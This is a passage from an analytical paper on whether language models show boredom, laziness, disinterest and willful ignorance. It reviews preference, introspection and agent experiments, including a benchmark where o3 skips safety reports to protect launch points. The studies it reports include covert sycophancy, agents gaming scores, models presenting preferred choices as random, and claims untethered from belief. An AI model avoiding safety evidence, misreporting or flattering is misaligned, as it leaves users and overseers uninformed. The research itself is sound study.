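A report is introspective only if it depends in the right way on the state it describes. A model that calls counting tedious because people call it that is not introspecting, even if the description is accurate. Tagliabue and Dung openly assume that the models can introspect on their preferences, so their results cannot establish that the models have this ability.

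Felix Binder and colleagues tested a model's self-knowledge directly in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained the model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the same responses from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information an outside observer lacked. It had this advantage when predicting simple properties of short answers, but not on more complex tasks.

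Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no evidence that models introspect about their knowledge of grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The two studies are compatible because Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves.

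Training can also give a model a disposition that it later describes correctly. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky economic choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When later asked about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Of these results, this is the closest to a report of character, but the models may have just learned to write as a risk-taking character, without observing anything about themselves.

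Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's internal states cause its reports about them. Lindsey inserted a pattern of activity associated with a particular concept into the model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Those reports depended on the inserted pattern, because the prompt gave no clue to the concept. But a model that usually misses an inserted concept cannot be relied on to report its motives accurately, and noticing a concept is much simpler than knowing why one left a file unopened.

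Post-training can also determine what a model says about itself. When Tagliabue and Dung were choosing models for the wellbeing questionnaire, most commercial models declined to answer up to 80–100% of the time. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. They point out that if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, or for saying that it suffers, those statements are not evidence of whether it does.

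### Reports of boredom and defiance

Suppose the hospital's agent writes that audits bore it. If it also rates audits low in separate sessions and when the question is worded differently, that is some evidence that it will choose other work when it can. The hospital could use this without deciding whether the agent feels anything. But it could not conclude from the report that the agent skipped this audit out of boredom. The agent might rate every audit equally low and still open those with warning signs, in which case something else explains why it skipped this one.

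To test whether the report is connected to the omission, a tester could prepare audits that are equally important and easy to read, but that the model rates as more or less tedious. If the model skips the audits it rated most tedious, and its ratings predict the omissions better than ratings by people or another model do, boredom becomes a more plausible explanation. A representationalist would still want to find the internal state that produces both the rating and the omission.

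A report of defiance is different, because writing "I will not take orders from this hospital" can itself be an act of refusal. If an agent writes this in reply to an order and then does not comply, it has disobeyed, whether or not it can introspect. The statement does not establish why it disobeyed, since role-play or an objection to that one order could also produce it. Han and colleagues found that personas changed self-descriptions far more than conduct, so an agent might also announce its defiance and then follow the order. An agent may also have learned in post-training to describe itself as cooperative, so comparing its responses to orders and to suggestions is a better test of rebelliousness than its self-description.

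## Experiments on task choice, effort and curiosity

Researchers can also observe which tasks a model chooses, or how much of an assigned task it finishes, instead of using questionnaires. The first widely discussed evidence of this kind was anecdotal. In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, returning fragments of code and telling them to fill in the rest. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints that December, saying it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any such change. Some users guessed that GPT-4 had learned from human writing to do less work before the holidays. One developer reported shorter answers when the prompt gave a date in December rather than May, but others could not reproduce the difference. In January 2024, OpenAI released a version meant to leave fewer tasks unfinished.

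The complaints about GPT-4 could not even establish that the model had changed. Many users were comparing new answers with their memory of old ones, and people who have heard that a model is lazy are more likely to notice a short answer. A real decline could also have had several causes, such as training that rewarded brevity. GPT-4 also had no other task to choose, so its short answers couldn't show that it preferred something else.

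In the other anecdote, Claude did have something else to do. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. The company reported that Claude had taken a break from a coding demonstration and begun to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. "Taken a break" suggests that Claude was tired of coding, but a stray click could also have led to the photographs, since Anthropic reported that Claude had stopped a screen recording by accidentally clicking on something. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to repeat the session many times with dull and interesting coding tasks, and count how often Claude left each kind of task.

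### Choosing between tedious and creative work

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a more controlled choice. Each trial offered two lists of the same kind of work, one twice as long as the other. The model had to name its choice on the first line and then do the job, so the experiment measured a revealed preference, not just a stated one. The three tedious jobs were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically, and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The three creative jobs were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Most pairs of lists ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160 items. Each model made 900 choices.

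A model that picks the shorter list may only be saving output. The researchers therefore compared tedious and creative jobs that needed the same amount of text. For each kind of job, they fitted a curve for the probability that the model chose the shorter list:

P(shorter) = σ(*a* + *b* log₂ *T*)

Here *T* is the average number of tokens the shorter job takes, *a* and *b* are fitted to the model's choices, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The tedium-aversion gap is the curve's average height for tedious jobs minus its average height for creative ones.

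Suppose that *a* is −3 and *b* is 0.5 for a model's tedious jobs. If the shorter list takes 64 tokens, log₂ *T* is 6 and the model chooses that list 50% of the time. At 256 tokens it does so 73% of the time, and at 1,024 tokens 88%. The curve's average height over this range is 0.72. If the model is equally likely to choose the short or the long list of creative jobs at every length, its average for those jobs is 0.50 and its gap is 0.22. If it chose lists only to save tokens, the gap would be about zero, because it would avoid long creative jobs just as much as long tedious ones.

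Most models avoided long lists more when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reasoned before answering, its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83. The more capable models in this group were more inclined both to avoid long tedious jobs and to take on long creative ones. Among the nine that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Both figures are uncertain because each group had so few models.

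The gap is good evidence that something besides length matters, but models may be avoiding errors rather than tedium. A temperature conversion has a single correct answer, unlike a joke, and the prompt told models not to show their working, which makes mistakes in a long list of conversions more likely. A model that avoided errors but didn't dislike repetition would therefore choose fewer conversions and might write more jokes. A tester could check this by adding a repetitive task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list. If models still chose the shorter list, error avoidance would be a poor explanation.

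Position bias complicates the comparison between models. In Wang and colleagues' other experiments, many of the models favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B preferred the first of two occupational tasks by a factor of 257. Because the researchers randomised the order of the lists, this bias could not create a tedium gap, but it could hide one. A model that always picks the first option will choose the shorter list about half the time, whatever the work is. Models that did not reason tended to have stronger position biases, so the gap may grow with capability partly because better models take both options into account, rather than because they dislike tedium more.

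### Preferred questions and unwelcome answers

Wang and colleagues also had each model write 20 essays about anything it liked. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays contemplative, and memory and attention were common themes. The researchers then had a model invent questions that might have prompted such essays. For example, an essay about the hidden complexity of fungi led to a casually worded question about what makes fungi so special. The researchers mixed 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real ones from Quora, and had models repeatedly choose one of two questions and answer it.

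Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions highest, followed by requests to explain a concept and requests for troubleshooting. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low with all 20. The researchers expressed the rankings as Elo scores, which chess players use to rate opponents. If one option scores *d* points more than another, the probability of choosing it is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

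The most and least preferred categories were typically over 600 points apart, which means a model would choose its favourite over its least favourite about 97% of the time.

"Leisure" is a loaded name, because answering a question about fungi is work too. The models may simply have a strong tendency to write reflective prose, which shows up in both their essays and their choices. A dispositionalist could reply that such a tendency is part of liking something, especially when it appears in two different settings. But a model had written the leisure questions and not the others, so a fairer comparison would use the same procedure to turn other kinds of text, such as product reviews, into questions.

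When the researchers told models that they had free time and gave them a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. So models have characteristic pastimes when invited to do as they please. Nobody had assigned these models any other work, so their behavior differs from abandoning a coding demonstration to look at photographs.

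The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers were likely to be unwelcome to the person asking. The researchers had each model rate questions for this likelihood. With other features held constant, a high rating lowered a question's score by 310 points on average. By the formula above, a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one with a low rating. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. The model avoids conversations in which it would have to disappoint the user, whereas ordinary sycophancy involves flattering them.

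They argue that a helpful and honest model would have no such aversion. That conclusion is hasty, because the model had to leave one question unanswered, and it might reasonably choose to answer the one where its answer would please somebody. The experiment also doesn't show that a model would answer dishonestly if it had to answer the other question. It does suggest a risk that an agent that chooses the order of its own work might keep putting off the reports nobody wants to receive. This would differ from willful ignorance, which involves avoiding learning the truth rather than avoiding telling it to others.

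### Where the preferences come from

Wang and colleagues describe many of these preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Developers want models to do tedious work, and users pay for it. Developers also have no obvious reason to train a model to avoid real estate tasks, which ranked last when models chose between samples of professional work. The researchers also say that AIs appear to have "private" preferences, much as individual people do.

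The evidence supports the modest claim better than the strong one. A preference that no developer intended may still come from complaints about dull work in the training text. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test which preferences existed before post-training, because they had no access to base models. If a base model showed the same aversion to sorting lists when continuing stories about office workers, calling the preference "private" would be misleading. Post-training could also create the preference by accident, for instance if human raters disliked long and repetitive answers.

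A later experiment shows that text can change such choices without anyone rewarding them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles and reports about why people use AI assistants. One set of documents claimed that most users want to exploit others. The researchers then used Wang and colleagues' method to offer the model tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. On their scale, the preference for helping the user over a third party was 1.57 in the original model and 0.15 in the model trained on these documents. This suggests that a model's unexplained preference could come from the text it was trained on, though the pattern was less clear in a second model.

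### Consistent choices

Preferences are arguably more likely to be real if they are consistent. If a model chooses sorting over metaphors, metaphors over clues, and clues over sorting, its choices form a circle and no ranking can describe them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that such circles were rarer in more capable models when the models stated which of two outcomes they preferred. Wang and colleagues found the same with revealed preferences. In their experiment with questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of circles was −0.67, and −0.60 after they excluded models with strong position biases. For professional tasks, however, the same exclusion weakened the correlation to −0.25, which was not significant.

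According to Wang and colleagues, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) instead studied trade-offs, using an artificial game in which a model tries to earn points but incurs a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earns the maximum. Unlike a simple ranking, a trade-off can show how much something matters to an agent. For example, someone who always chooses tea over coffee may still be unwilling to walk across the room for tea.

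Coherence is also weak evidence of caring, since a program that sorts files by date is perfectly consistent but doesn't care about anything. Caring in Frankfurt's sense has to guide conduct, so it matters more whether a model's preferences influence anything besides the choices researchers used to measure them.

### Whether preferences affect the quality of work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of one nationality or another, and inferred a ranking from its choices. The rankings were consistent enough to predict choices the researchers had held back with 94% accuracy. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about a similar experiment, reports mostly unsurprising preferences, such as for elephants over cockroaches.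 But those models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, which would be alarming if it affected their work.

Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three other models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

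The table shows how often the judges preferred the first of the two versions, excluding ties. If the difference in the prompt had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

| Comparison | First version preferred |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Explicit plea for effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
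| Harmful outcome, against no promised outcome | 40.5% |

Offering a model its favourite outcomes as a prize did not reliably improve its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A plea for effort did so in 25 of them, which rules out the simple explanation that the models were already doing their best. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models did not simply ignore what the prompt said about the prize.

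The result does not quite prove that models are indifferent to these outcomes, because a model could have a preference and keep it out of its work. A translator who prefers one charity to another may still translate equally well for both because she thinks every client deserves good work. Post-training may have given the models a similar habit of treating all tasks equally, except harmful ones. The researchers conclude only that a coherent ranking is not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate the model.

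Preferences do seem to have an effect when the task itself involves choosing. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models act on their preferences among entities without being told to. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusal patterns matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

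*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found something similar. When a user asked for a random choice between two leisure activities, several models tended to pick the one they had said they preferred in a separate conversation, and mostly presented the pick as random. In a smaller exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is the clearest counterexample to Zhou and Ackerman's result, though it needs repeating. The two results may also be compatible, since a model attempting a difficult transfer must repeatedly decide whether to continue, while one writing a competition essay has no obvious point at which to stop.

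Predicting one kind of choice from another can be hard. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to separate questions, then used the estimates to predict how the models would play the last round of economic games, where players have no future moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the models' actual play most consistently on how much money the model itself received.

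If the hospital's agent ranks audits below other work, we can reasonably expect it to choose other work when it can. But this doesn't mean it will read an audit carelessly when someone tells it to read one.

### Solutions that agents see and do not use

An agent may also fail to follow up something useful without having chosen anything else. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them while working. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, two sets of programming and computer tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like emails and calendars, it was a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted how often an agent saw the file's name or the command's description, and how often it then tried to read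 the file or run the command.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it tried to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover three open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. Even when the researchers named the file "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST", gpt-oss-120b opened it in only 7% of runs on SWE-Bench.

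Engländer and colleagues say that the agents lack environmental curiosity, which they define as the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. To check whether the agents had instead avoided the solution on purpose, perhaps suspecting a trap, the researchers had another model read what each agent wrote in the three steps after it saw the solution. The model found no cases in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious, and at most 5% in which an agent said it preferred its own approach.

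In most of the remaining cases, the agent never mentioned the solution. The proportion ranged from over 99% for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld to 50% for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. In another 45% of those Terminal-Bench cases, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution but made no plan to use it. "Never noticed" therefore fairly describes some of these failures, but not all.

Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an agent, so an agent that never mentions the solution may still be avoiding it. The effect of longer reasoning is better evidence against avoidance. In Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, the agent tried to use it 18% of the time when set to reason briefly and 46% when set to reason at length. An agent deliberately avoiding the solution would have no reason to try it more often after thinking longer. The overall rate of use also rose, from 37% to 53%, when the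 researchers interrupted the agent as it found the solution and gave it a neutral reminder to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant. When told to run the file, the agent did so in 95% of runs, so inability to open the file does not explain why it often left the solution unused.

The agents' behaviour is not good evidence of disinterest, even though the paper's title says that they "ignore" the solution. The agents appeared to be trying to finish the task, and the solution would have helped them do so. An agent that cared about finishing and understood what the file contained would have opened it. More plausibly, the agents often failed to connect what they saw with what they were trying to do. If so, they lacked the understanding of the solution that disinterest in it would require.

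Training and habit probably contributed. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool as well as a basic command line made them better at SWE-Bench tasks but less likely to use a solution they had seen. In one set-up, gpt-oss-120b tried to use the solution in 11% of runs with the extra tool, down from 17% without it. The researchers suggest that the tool triggers a familiar routine of editing before looking around. Similarly, a model they trained only on AppWorld tasks succeeded more often on its first attempt at such tasks than one trained on a wider range (44% against 35%), but it used the solution less often (4% against 6%). They suspect that training examples rarely contain surprises, so agents learn to look for the information they expect and pass over the rest. They also tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected information, and none worked.

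The hospital's agent might likewise have seen the audit as just one name in a long list of files. If so, a message asking it to consider whether anything in the folder matters to the launch should often be enough to make it open the audit. The message should not name the audit, because that would test the agent's obedience instead of its attention.

### Short answers

The complaints about GPT-4 were about a different failure, where the model does the right kind of work but stops early. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured this in GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. They used three prompts: a multi-part question about quantum mechanics, a request for 8 to 10 challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a request for a 1,000-word essay. They ran each prompt with and without an added instruction to be as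 thorough as possible.

GPT-4o's essay was 326 words long without the instruction to be thorough and 988 with it. DeepSeek's went from 130 words to 712. On the quantum question, GPT-4o left out two of the five topics. On the list, it gave 5 challenges instead of at least 8. The instruction did not lengthen its list answer, which was 299 words without it and 269 with it.

Ma and Liu call the behaviour laziness and say that the models choose not to write more. The essays show that the models could write much more than they did by default. But the same shortfall appeared with a physics explanation, a list and an economic essay, so it looks like a general habit of giving short answers rather than a lack of interest in any one subject. Ma and Liu suggest that post-training may have rewarded concise answers. The study tested only two models on three prompts, and the version with the added instruction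 also used a setting that makes output more random, so the researchers can't attribute the whole difference to the instruction.

Some omissions may also come from the difficulty of satisfying many requirements at once. Ma and Liu cite work by Harada and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4o followed all of ten instructions only about 15% of the time. A model could get this result without being careless about any particular instruction. If it follows each one 83% of the time, and success on one doesn't affect the others, it will follow all ten in 0.83¹⁰, or about 15%, of cases. In the same study, having the model check its answer against the instructions roughly doubled the success rate, which suggests that many of the omissions were oversights.

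Forgetting is a less likely explanation, at least for short prompts. In another of Ma and Liu's experiments, the models had to remember 12 facts through a long conversation full of irrelevant text. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 after 140 turns, and DeepSeek after 200. A model that can do that has presumably not forgotten a word count it received one message earlier.

### Claims that do not follow beliefs

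In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure indifference to truth, as Frankfurt described it, in language models. They use the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers to estimate how likely it considers a statement to be true, then compare that estimate with whether the model asserts the statement to a user. Their bullshit index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two.

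Suppose a shopping assistant gives each of two phones a 90% chance of being waterproof and each of two others a 10% chance. If it tells customers that only the first two are waterproof, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it says that only the other two are, *r* is −1 and the index is still 0, because lying consistently also depends on what the assistant considers likely. If it says that one phone from each pair is waterproof, *r* is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are unrelated to what it considers likely.

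Liang, Hu and colleagues found that training on human feedback increased the index. One explanation is that people tend to rate pleasing answers higher, so a model can earn a high rating with a confident claim whether or not it considers the claim true. This is closer to disinterest than anything in the experiments on short answers or unused solutions, because the model has an estimate of the truth but its assertions do not follow that estimate. But disinterest requires caring about something, and a high index does not show that the model does. It also does not show a general indifference to truth, because a model that says whatever pleases a customer may still rely on accurate estimates when it writes code.

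### Aversion, disinterest and habit in the unread audit

The best evidence of aversion comes from Wang and colleagues, because their models turned down work they could do in favour of similar work. If the hospital's agent left the audit unread because of an aversion to tedium, it should prefer a short, dull audit to a long, dull one, but be willing to read a long audit that is varied and interesting. It should show the same preferences when a reading error would be harmless. Such an aversion is compatible with caring about patients, just as a conscientious nurse may hate paperwork.

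An agent with a habit of brevity would instead open the audit, read only the first page or summarise it in three lines, and do the same with documents on every other subject. Asking for a full summary should mostly fix this, as it did with the essays. If the agent didn't notice the audit, a neutral reminder should help.

An agent that had no interest in patients might pass all of these tests. It would read the audit when told to, describe the fault accurately and at length, and then launch the program unless a failure lowered its score. Zhou and Ackerman's models behaved most like this agent, since they ranked outcomes consistently but worked no harder for the ones they preferred. However, their task was a writing competition, so they had no opportunity to protect the people they had chosen to save.

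## Experiments on avoiding and distorting evidence

According to Lynch, willfully ignorant people avoid finding something out because they do not want to know it. Others cannot observe this motive directly, so experimental economists test for it by comparing how people act when told that a choice hurts somebody with how similar people act when they can avoid finding out.

### The hidden-information game

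Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the standard version of this test in 2007. One player, the dictator, picks option A for $6 or option B for $5. In the baseline game, both players know that the recipient gets $1 from A and $5 from B, so the dictator can give the recipient $4 more by giving up $1. In the hidden version, a coin toss has settled whether the recipient's payments are the same as in the baseline or swapped, in which case A is better for both players. The dictator can click a button to find out for free, or choose without knowing.

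In the baseline, 26% of dictators took the selfish option. In the hidden version, 44% did not click the button. Including those who clicked, learned that A would hurt the other player and chose it anyway, 53% acted inconsistently with a preference for fair outcomes. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, point out that if people cared only about how much each player received, at most 26% should have stayed ignorant, because anyone who would choose B in the baseline has a use for the information. So some people will give up a dollar when they know it helps the other player, but would rather not know whether it does. Dana and colleagues used the term "moral wiggle room" for the opportunity that uncertainty gives people to act selfishly.

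Dictators may have had more mundane reasons not to click. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences by making each dictator open one of two folders, one that revealed the other player's payments and one that did not. Of the dictators, 53% opened the folder that left them ignorant, and all of them chose option A. When A hurt the other player, only 22% of dictators chose B, compared with 78% in the baseline. The study had only 54 participants, half of them recipients, but later experiments had similar results. A 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues (abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News) covers 6,531 people, 40% of whom avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. People chose altruistically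 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they were given it.

The dictators were anonymous, so they did not need an excuse to offer anyone else. Grossman and van der Weele suggest that they wanted one for themselves. In their model, people cannot observe their own motives directly and have to infer them from what they do. A person's utility is:

U = *a*(θ*W* − *h*) − *kI* + μ*E*(θ)

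Here *a* is 1 if the person helps and 0 if not, *W* is the benefit to others, θ is how much the person cares about that benefit, and *h* is what they give up by helping. *I* is 1 if the person looks at the information, and *k* is what they give up by looking. The last term is the value of self-image, where *E*(θ) is how caring the person would seem to someone who saw what they knew and did, and μ is how much this matters to them.

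Suppose, with invented figures, that helping someone costs Anna $5, that she values the benefit to them at $2, and that there is an even chance that her help would do any good. Seeing herself as generous is worth $4 to her, being unsure is worth $3, and knowing that she acted selfishly is worth nothing. If she checks and learns that her help would do no good, she keeps her money and still sees herself as generous, which is worth $4. If she learns that it would do some good, she helps, because helping leaves her with $1 (2 − 5 + 4) and refusing leaves her with nothing. Checking is therefore worth $2.50 on average, while staying ignorant is worth $3. Anna would act on the information, and that is partly why she avoids it. Grossman and van der Weele (2017) note in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that ignorance helps such a person keep believing that they would have behaved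 well if they had known.

The model has two testable consequences. First, once Anna has committed herself to a choice for each possible outcome of the coin toss, ignorance no longer protects her, so she may as well satisfy her curiosity. In an experiment with the payments Dana and colleagues used, Grossman and van der Weele found that 54% of dictators stayed ignorant when they could look only before choosing, compared with 26% when they could look only after committing themselves. Someone who cared only about the payments would have had more reason to look beforehand. Second, some people should pay not to know. In another experiment, with larger payments, 12% of dictators gave up €0.50 to stay ignorant, although the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 28%.

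The dictators in these experiments meet most of Lynch's conditions fairly well. They have a well-founded suspicion because they know the odds, and they could settle the matter with one click. Whether they ought to click is arguable. The evidence about timing and payment suggests that they do not want to know, which is usually the hardest condition to check.

### Whether points explain the skipped reports

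Tafveez designed his benchmark, SAFE, to detect any avoidance of this kind in language models. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected an offered safety report in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. In other versions of the 900 scenarios, the prompt mentioned a report that might exist in the project's records, or only some background records that might be relevant. Although a report that may not exist is easy to ignore, all four models looked for it slightly more often than they opened the offered one.

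The skip rates alone do not show why the model skipped inspections, because inspecting usually lowered its score. If every undetected problem makes the launch fail, inspecting raises the expected score when the deduction is below 150*p* points, where *p* is the chance of a problem. The table applies this rule, which does not come from Tafveez, to the probabilities and deductions in the experiment.

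| Chance of a problem | Value of the report (150*p*) | No deduction | 10 points | 30 points | 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | inspect | inspect | skip | skip |
| 40% | 60 points | inspect | inspect | inspect | either |
| 70% | 105 points | inspect | inspect | inspect | inspect |

An agent that followed the rule would skip in at most a quarter of these combinations, but o3 skipped more than half the time. The difference probably comes from the assumption that every problem makes the launch fail. Tafveez's mildest problem was a documentation error that affected no users, and his prompts did not state the probability, *f*, that a launch would fail if a problem went undetected. Launching with a known problem earns 100(1 − *f*) − 150*f*, or 100 − 250*f*, points on average. If *f* is below 40%, this is more than the 0 points for halting, so the agent would launch whatever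 the report contained, and the report is worth nothing to it. If *f* is above 40%, the report is worth *p*(250*f* − 100) points, which comes to 150*p* when failure is certain.

This explains many of o3's skips. o3 rarely inspected when the possible problem was negligible, and an agent that considers only points has no reason to spend them on a report about a documentation error. Opus inspected in 85% of these cases, far more often than such an agent would.

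The revised calculation also partly explains the models' weak response to probability. Suppose the two milder kinds of problem never make a launch fail and the two graver kinds always do. As *p* rises from 10% to 70%, the inspection rate should then rise by 50 percentage points for the graver problems and not at all for the milder ones, or by about 25 points overall. The observed rises were 21 points for Sonnet, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 13 for o3. But o3 inspected slightly less often at 70% than at 40%, which makes no sense for any value of *f*, because a report never becomes less valuable as a problem becomes more likely.

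The models also inspected too often when the possible problem was severe. Sonnet did so in 98% of these runs, so it must usually have given up 60 points even when the chance of a problem was 10% and the report was worth at most 15. The models seem to have decided which problems were worth checking for and then paid little attention to how likely each one was. This is a poor way to maximise points, but it is nearly the opposite of avoiding bad news, since the models inspected more often when the news might be worse.

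### The cost of looking and the duty created by knowing

People often avoid information because it would oblige them to do something. To test whether models do the same, Tafveez independently varied two things across 50 scenarios. Inspecting the records deducted either no points or 60. The prompt said either that the model could use what it found as it liked, or that it must deal with any problem before launch. In one version of this duty, the prompt also said that dealing with the problem might delay or cancel the project. A model that avoids knowledge because of the duty should skip the inspection even when it deducts no points.

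| Model | Free, no duty | Free, duty that may cancel the launch | 60 points, no duty | 60 points, duty that may cancel the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% | little change |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% | little change |

When inspection was free and there was no duty, every model inspected every time. Adding the duty did not reduce free inspections by Opus and GPT-5.5, and it made them more willing to pay for an inspection. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty makes inspection look like a normal part of the job. Whatever the reason, the duty should have made an agent that did not want to know less willing to inspect, and it had only a small effect of this kind on Sonnet. These three models therefore fail Lynch's condition on motive in this experiment, even though they skipped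 many of the reports they had to pay for.

The exception is o3, which looked in only 40% of cases when a finding might cancel the launch. When the prompt stated the duty but not the possibility of cancellation, it looked in 86%. Tafveez concludes that o3 was mostly protecting the points for a successful launch, and that the duty itself mattered less. The scoring supports this conclusion, because an agent that wants points would rather launch with a problem that is too minor to make the launch fail. For example, if there is a 40% chance of such a problem and finding it always leads to cancellation, not looking earns 100 points, while looking earns 60 on average.

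However, this does not rule out willful ignorance in o3. The dictators who did not press the button were also protecting a payment they might have given up if they had known more. Lynch's boss does want to stay ignorant, though only so that he can deny knowing. An agent that turns down free information because the information might stop the launch has a similar motive, if it has motives at all. On this reading, o3's behaviour is the best evidence of willful ignorance in the experiment.

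The model's response may depend on how the prompt describes the threat. In a separate condition, the prompt warned that merely requesting the report would trigger a mandatory review that might cancel the project. If o3 feared cancellation, it should have requested the report less often, but it requested it more often than at the ordinary prices. Tafveez also chose the 50 scenarios partly because models had been sensitive to wording in them, so the 40% is not an estimate of how o3 behaves in general.

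Another comparison may exaggerate how unusual o3 is. When Tafveez removed the duty from selected cases where a model had skipped, o3 changed its decision in 64% of them, Sonnet in 8% and GPT-5.5 in none. But GPT-5.5 had never skipped a free inspection in the version with possible cancellation, so all of its selected cases must have included the 60-point charge. That charge was still a reason to skip after he removed the duty.

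Some of Lynch's other conditions may not have been met either. When a model skipped the report, the scenario ended, so there was no hidden fault for it to be ignorant of. Its only reason to suspect a fault was a statistic about similar projects. The prompts also cast the model in roles such as clinical director or head of security. A person in such a role arguably should read a free report, but it is less clear that they should give up most of the value of a launch to read one.

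When models chose to read the report and it revealed a problem serious enough to require a halt, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This is encouraging, but models may behave differently in runs where they choose not to look. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, people who chose to look were more generous than the dictators as a whole. To find out whether a model that skips the report would have acted on it, a tester has to give it the report anyway.

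### The reasons models give for skipping

Tafveez had another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, sort the models' justifications into categories. It classed at least 99% of those for skipping as weighing costs against benefits. It found none that treated ignorance as an advantage, for example by saying that finding a problem would only leave the model responsible for a delay. Gemini had to check for such remarks first and could use the cost-benefit label only if nothing else fitted, so the larger category did not hide them.

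How strongly the lack of admissions counts against avoidance depends on how often an avoiding model would admit its motive. When offered a report directly, o3 skipped it about 775 times. If an avoiding model admitted its motive in 1% of its justifications, and the justifications were independent, the chance of finding no admission in 775 would be only 0.04%. But the justifications are not independent, because the same training shaped them all. If post-training has taught a model never to write that it would rather not know, we should expect no admissions whether or not it is avoiding the report. People rarely admit this motive either, which is why economists test for it with prices and timing.

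The mismatches between the models' justifications and their choices were also large. Among selected cases where a model had skipped some vague background records, Tafveez rewrote the prompt to mention a possible report. This edit changed the choice in 48–80% of cases, depending on the model, but only 20–68% of the new justifications mentioned it. By contrast, justifications mentioned changes in probability more often than those changes affected the choice. When he raised the chance of a problem to 70%, Sonnet mentioned the higher figure in over 90% of its justifications but switched to inspecting in only 30% of cases.

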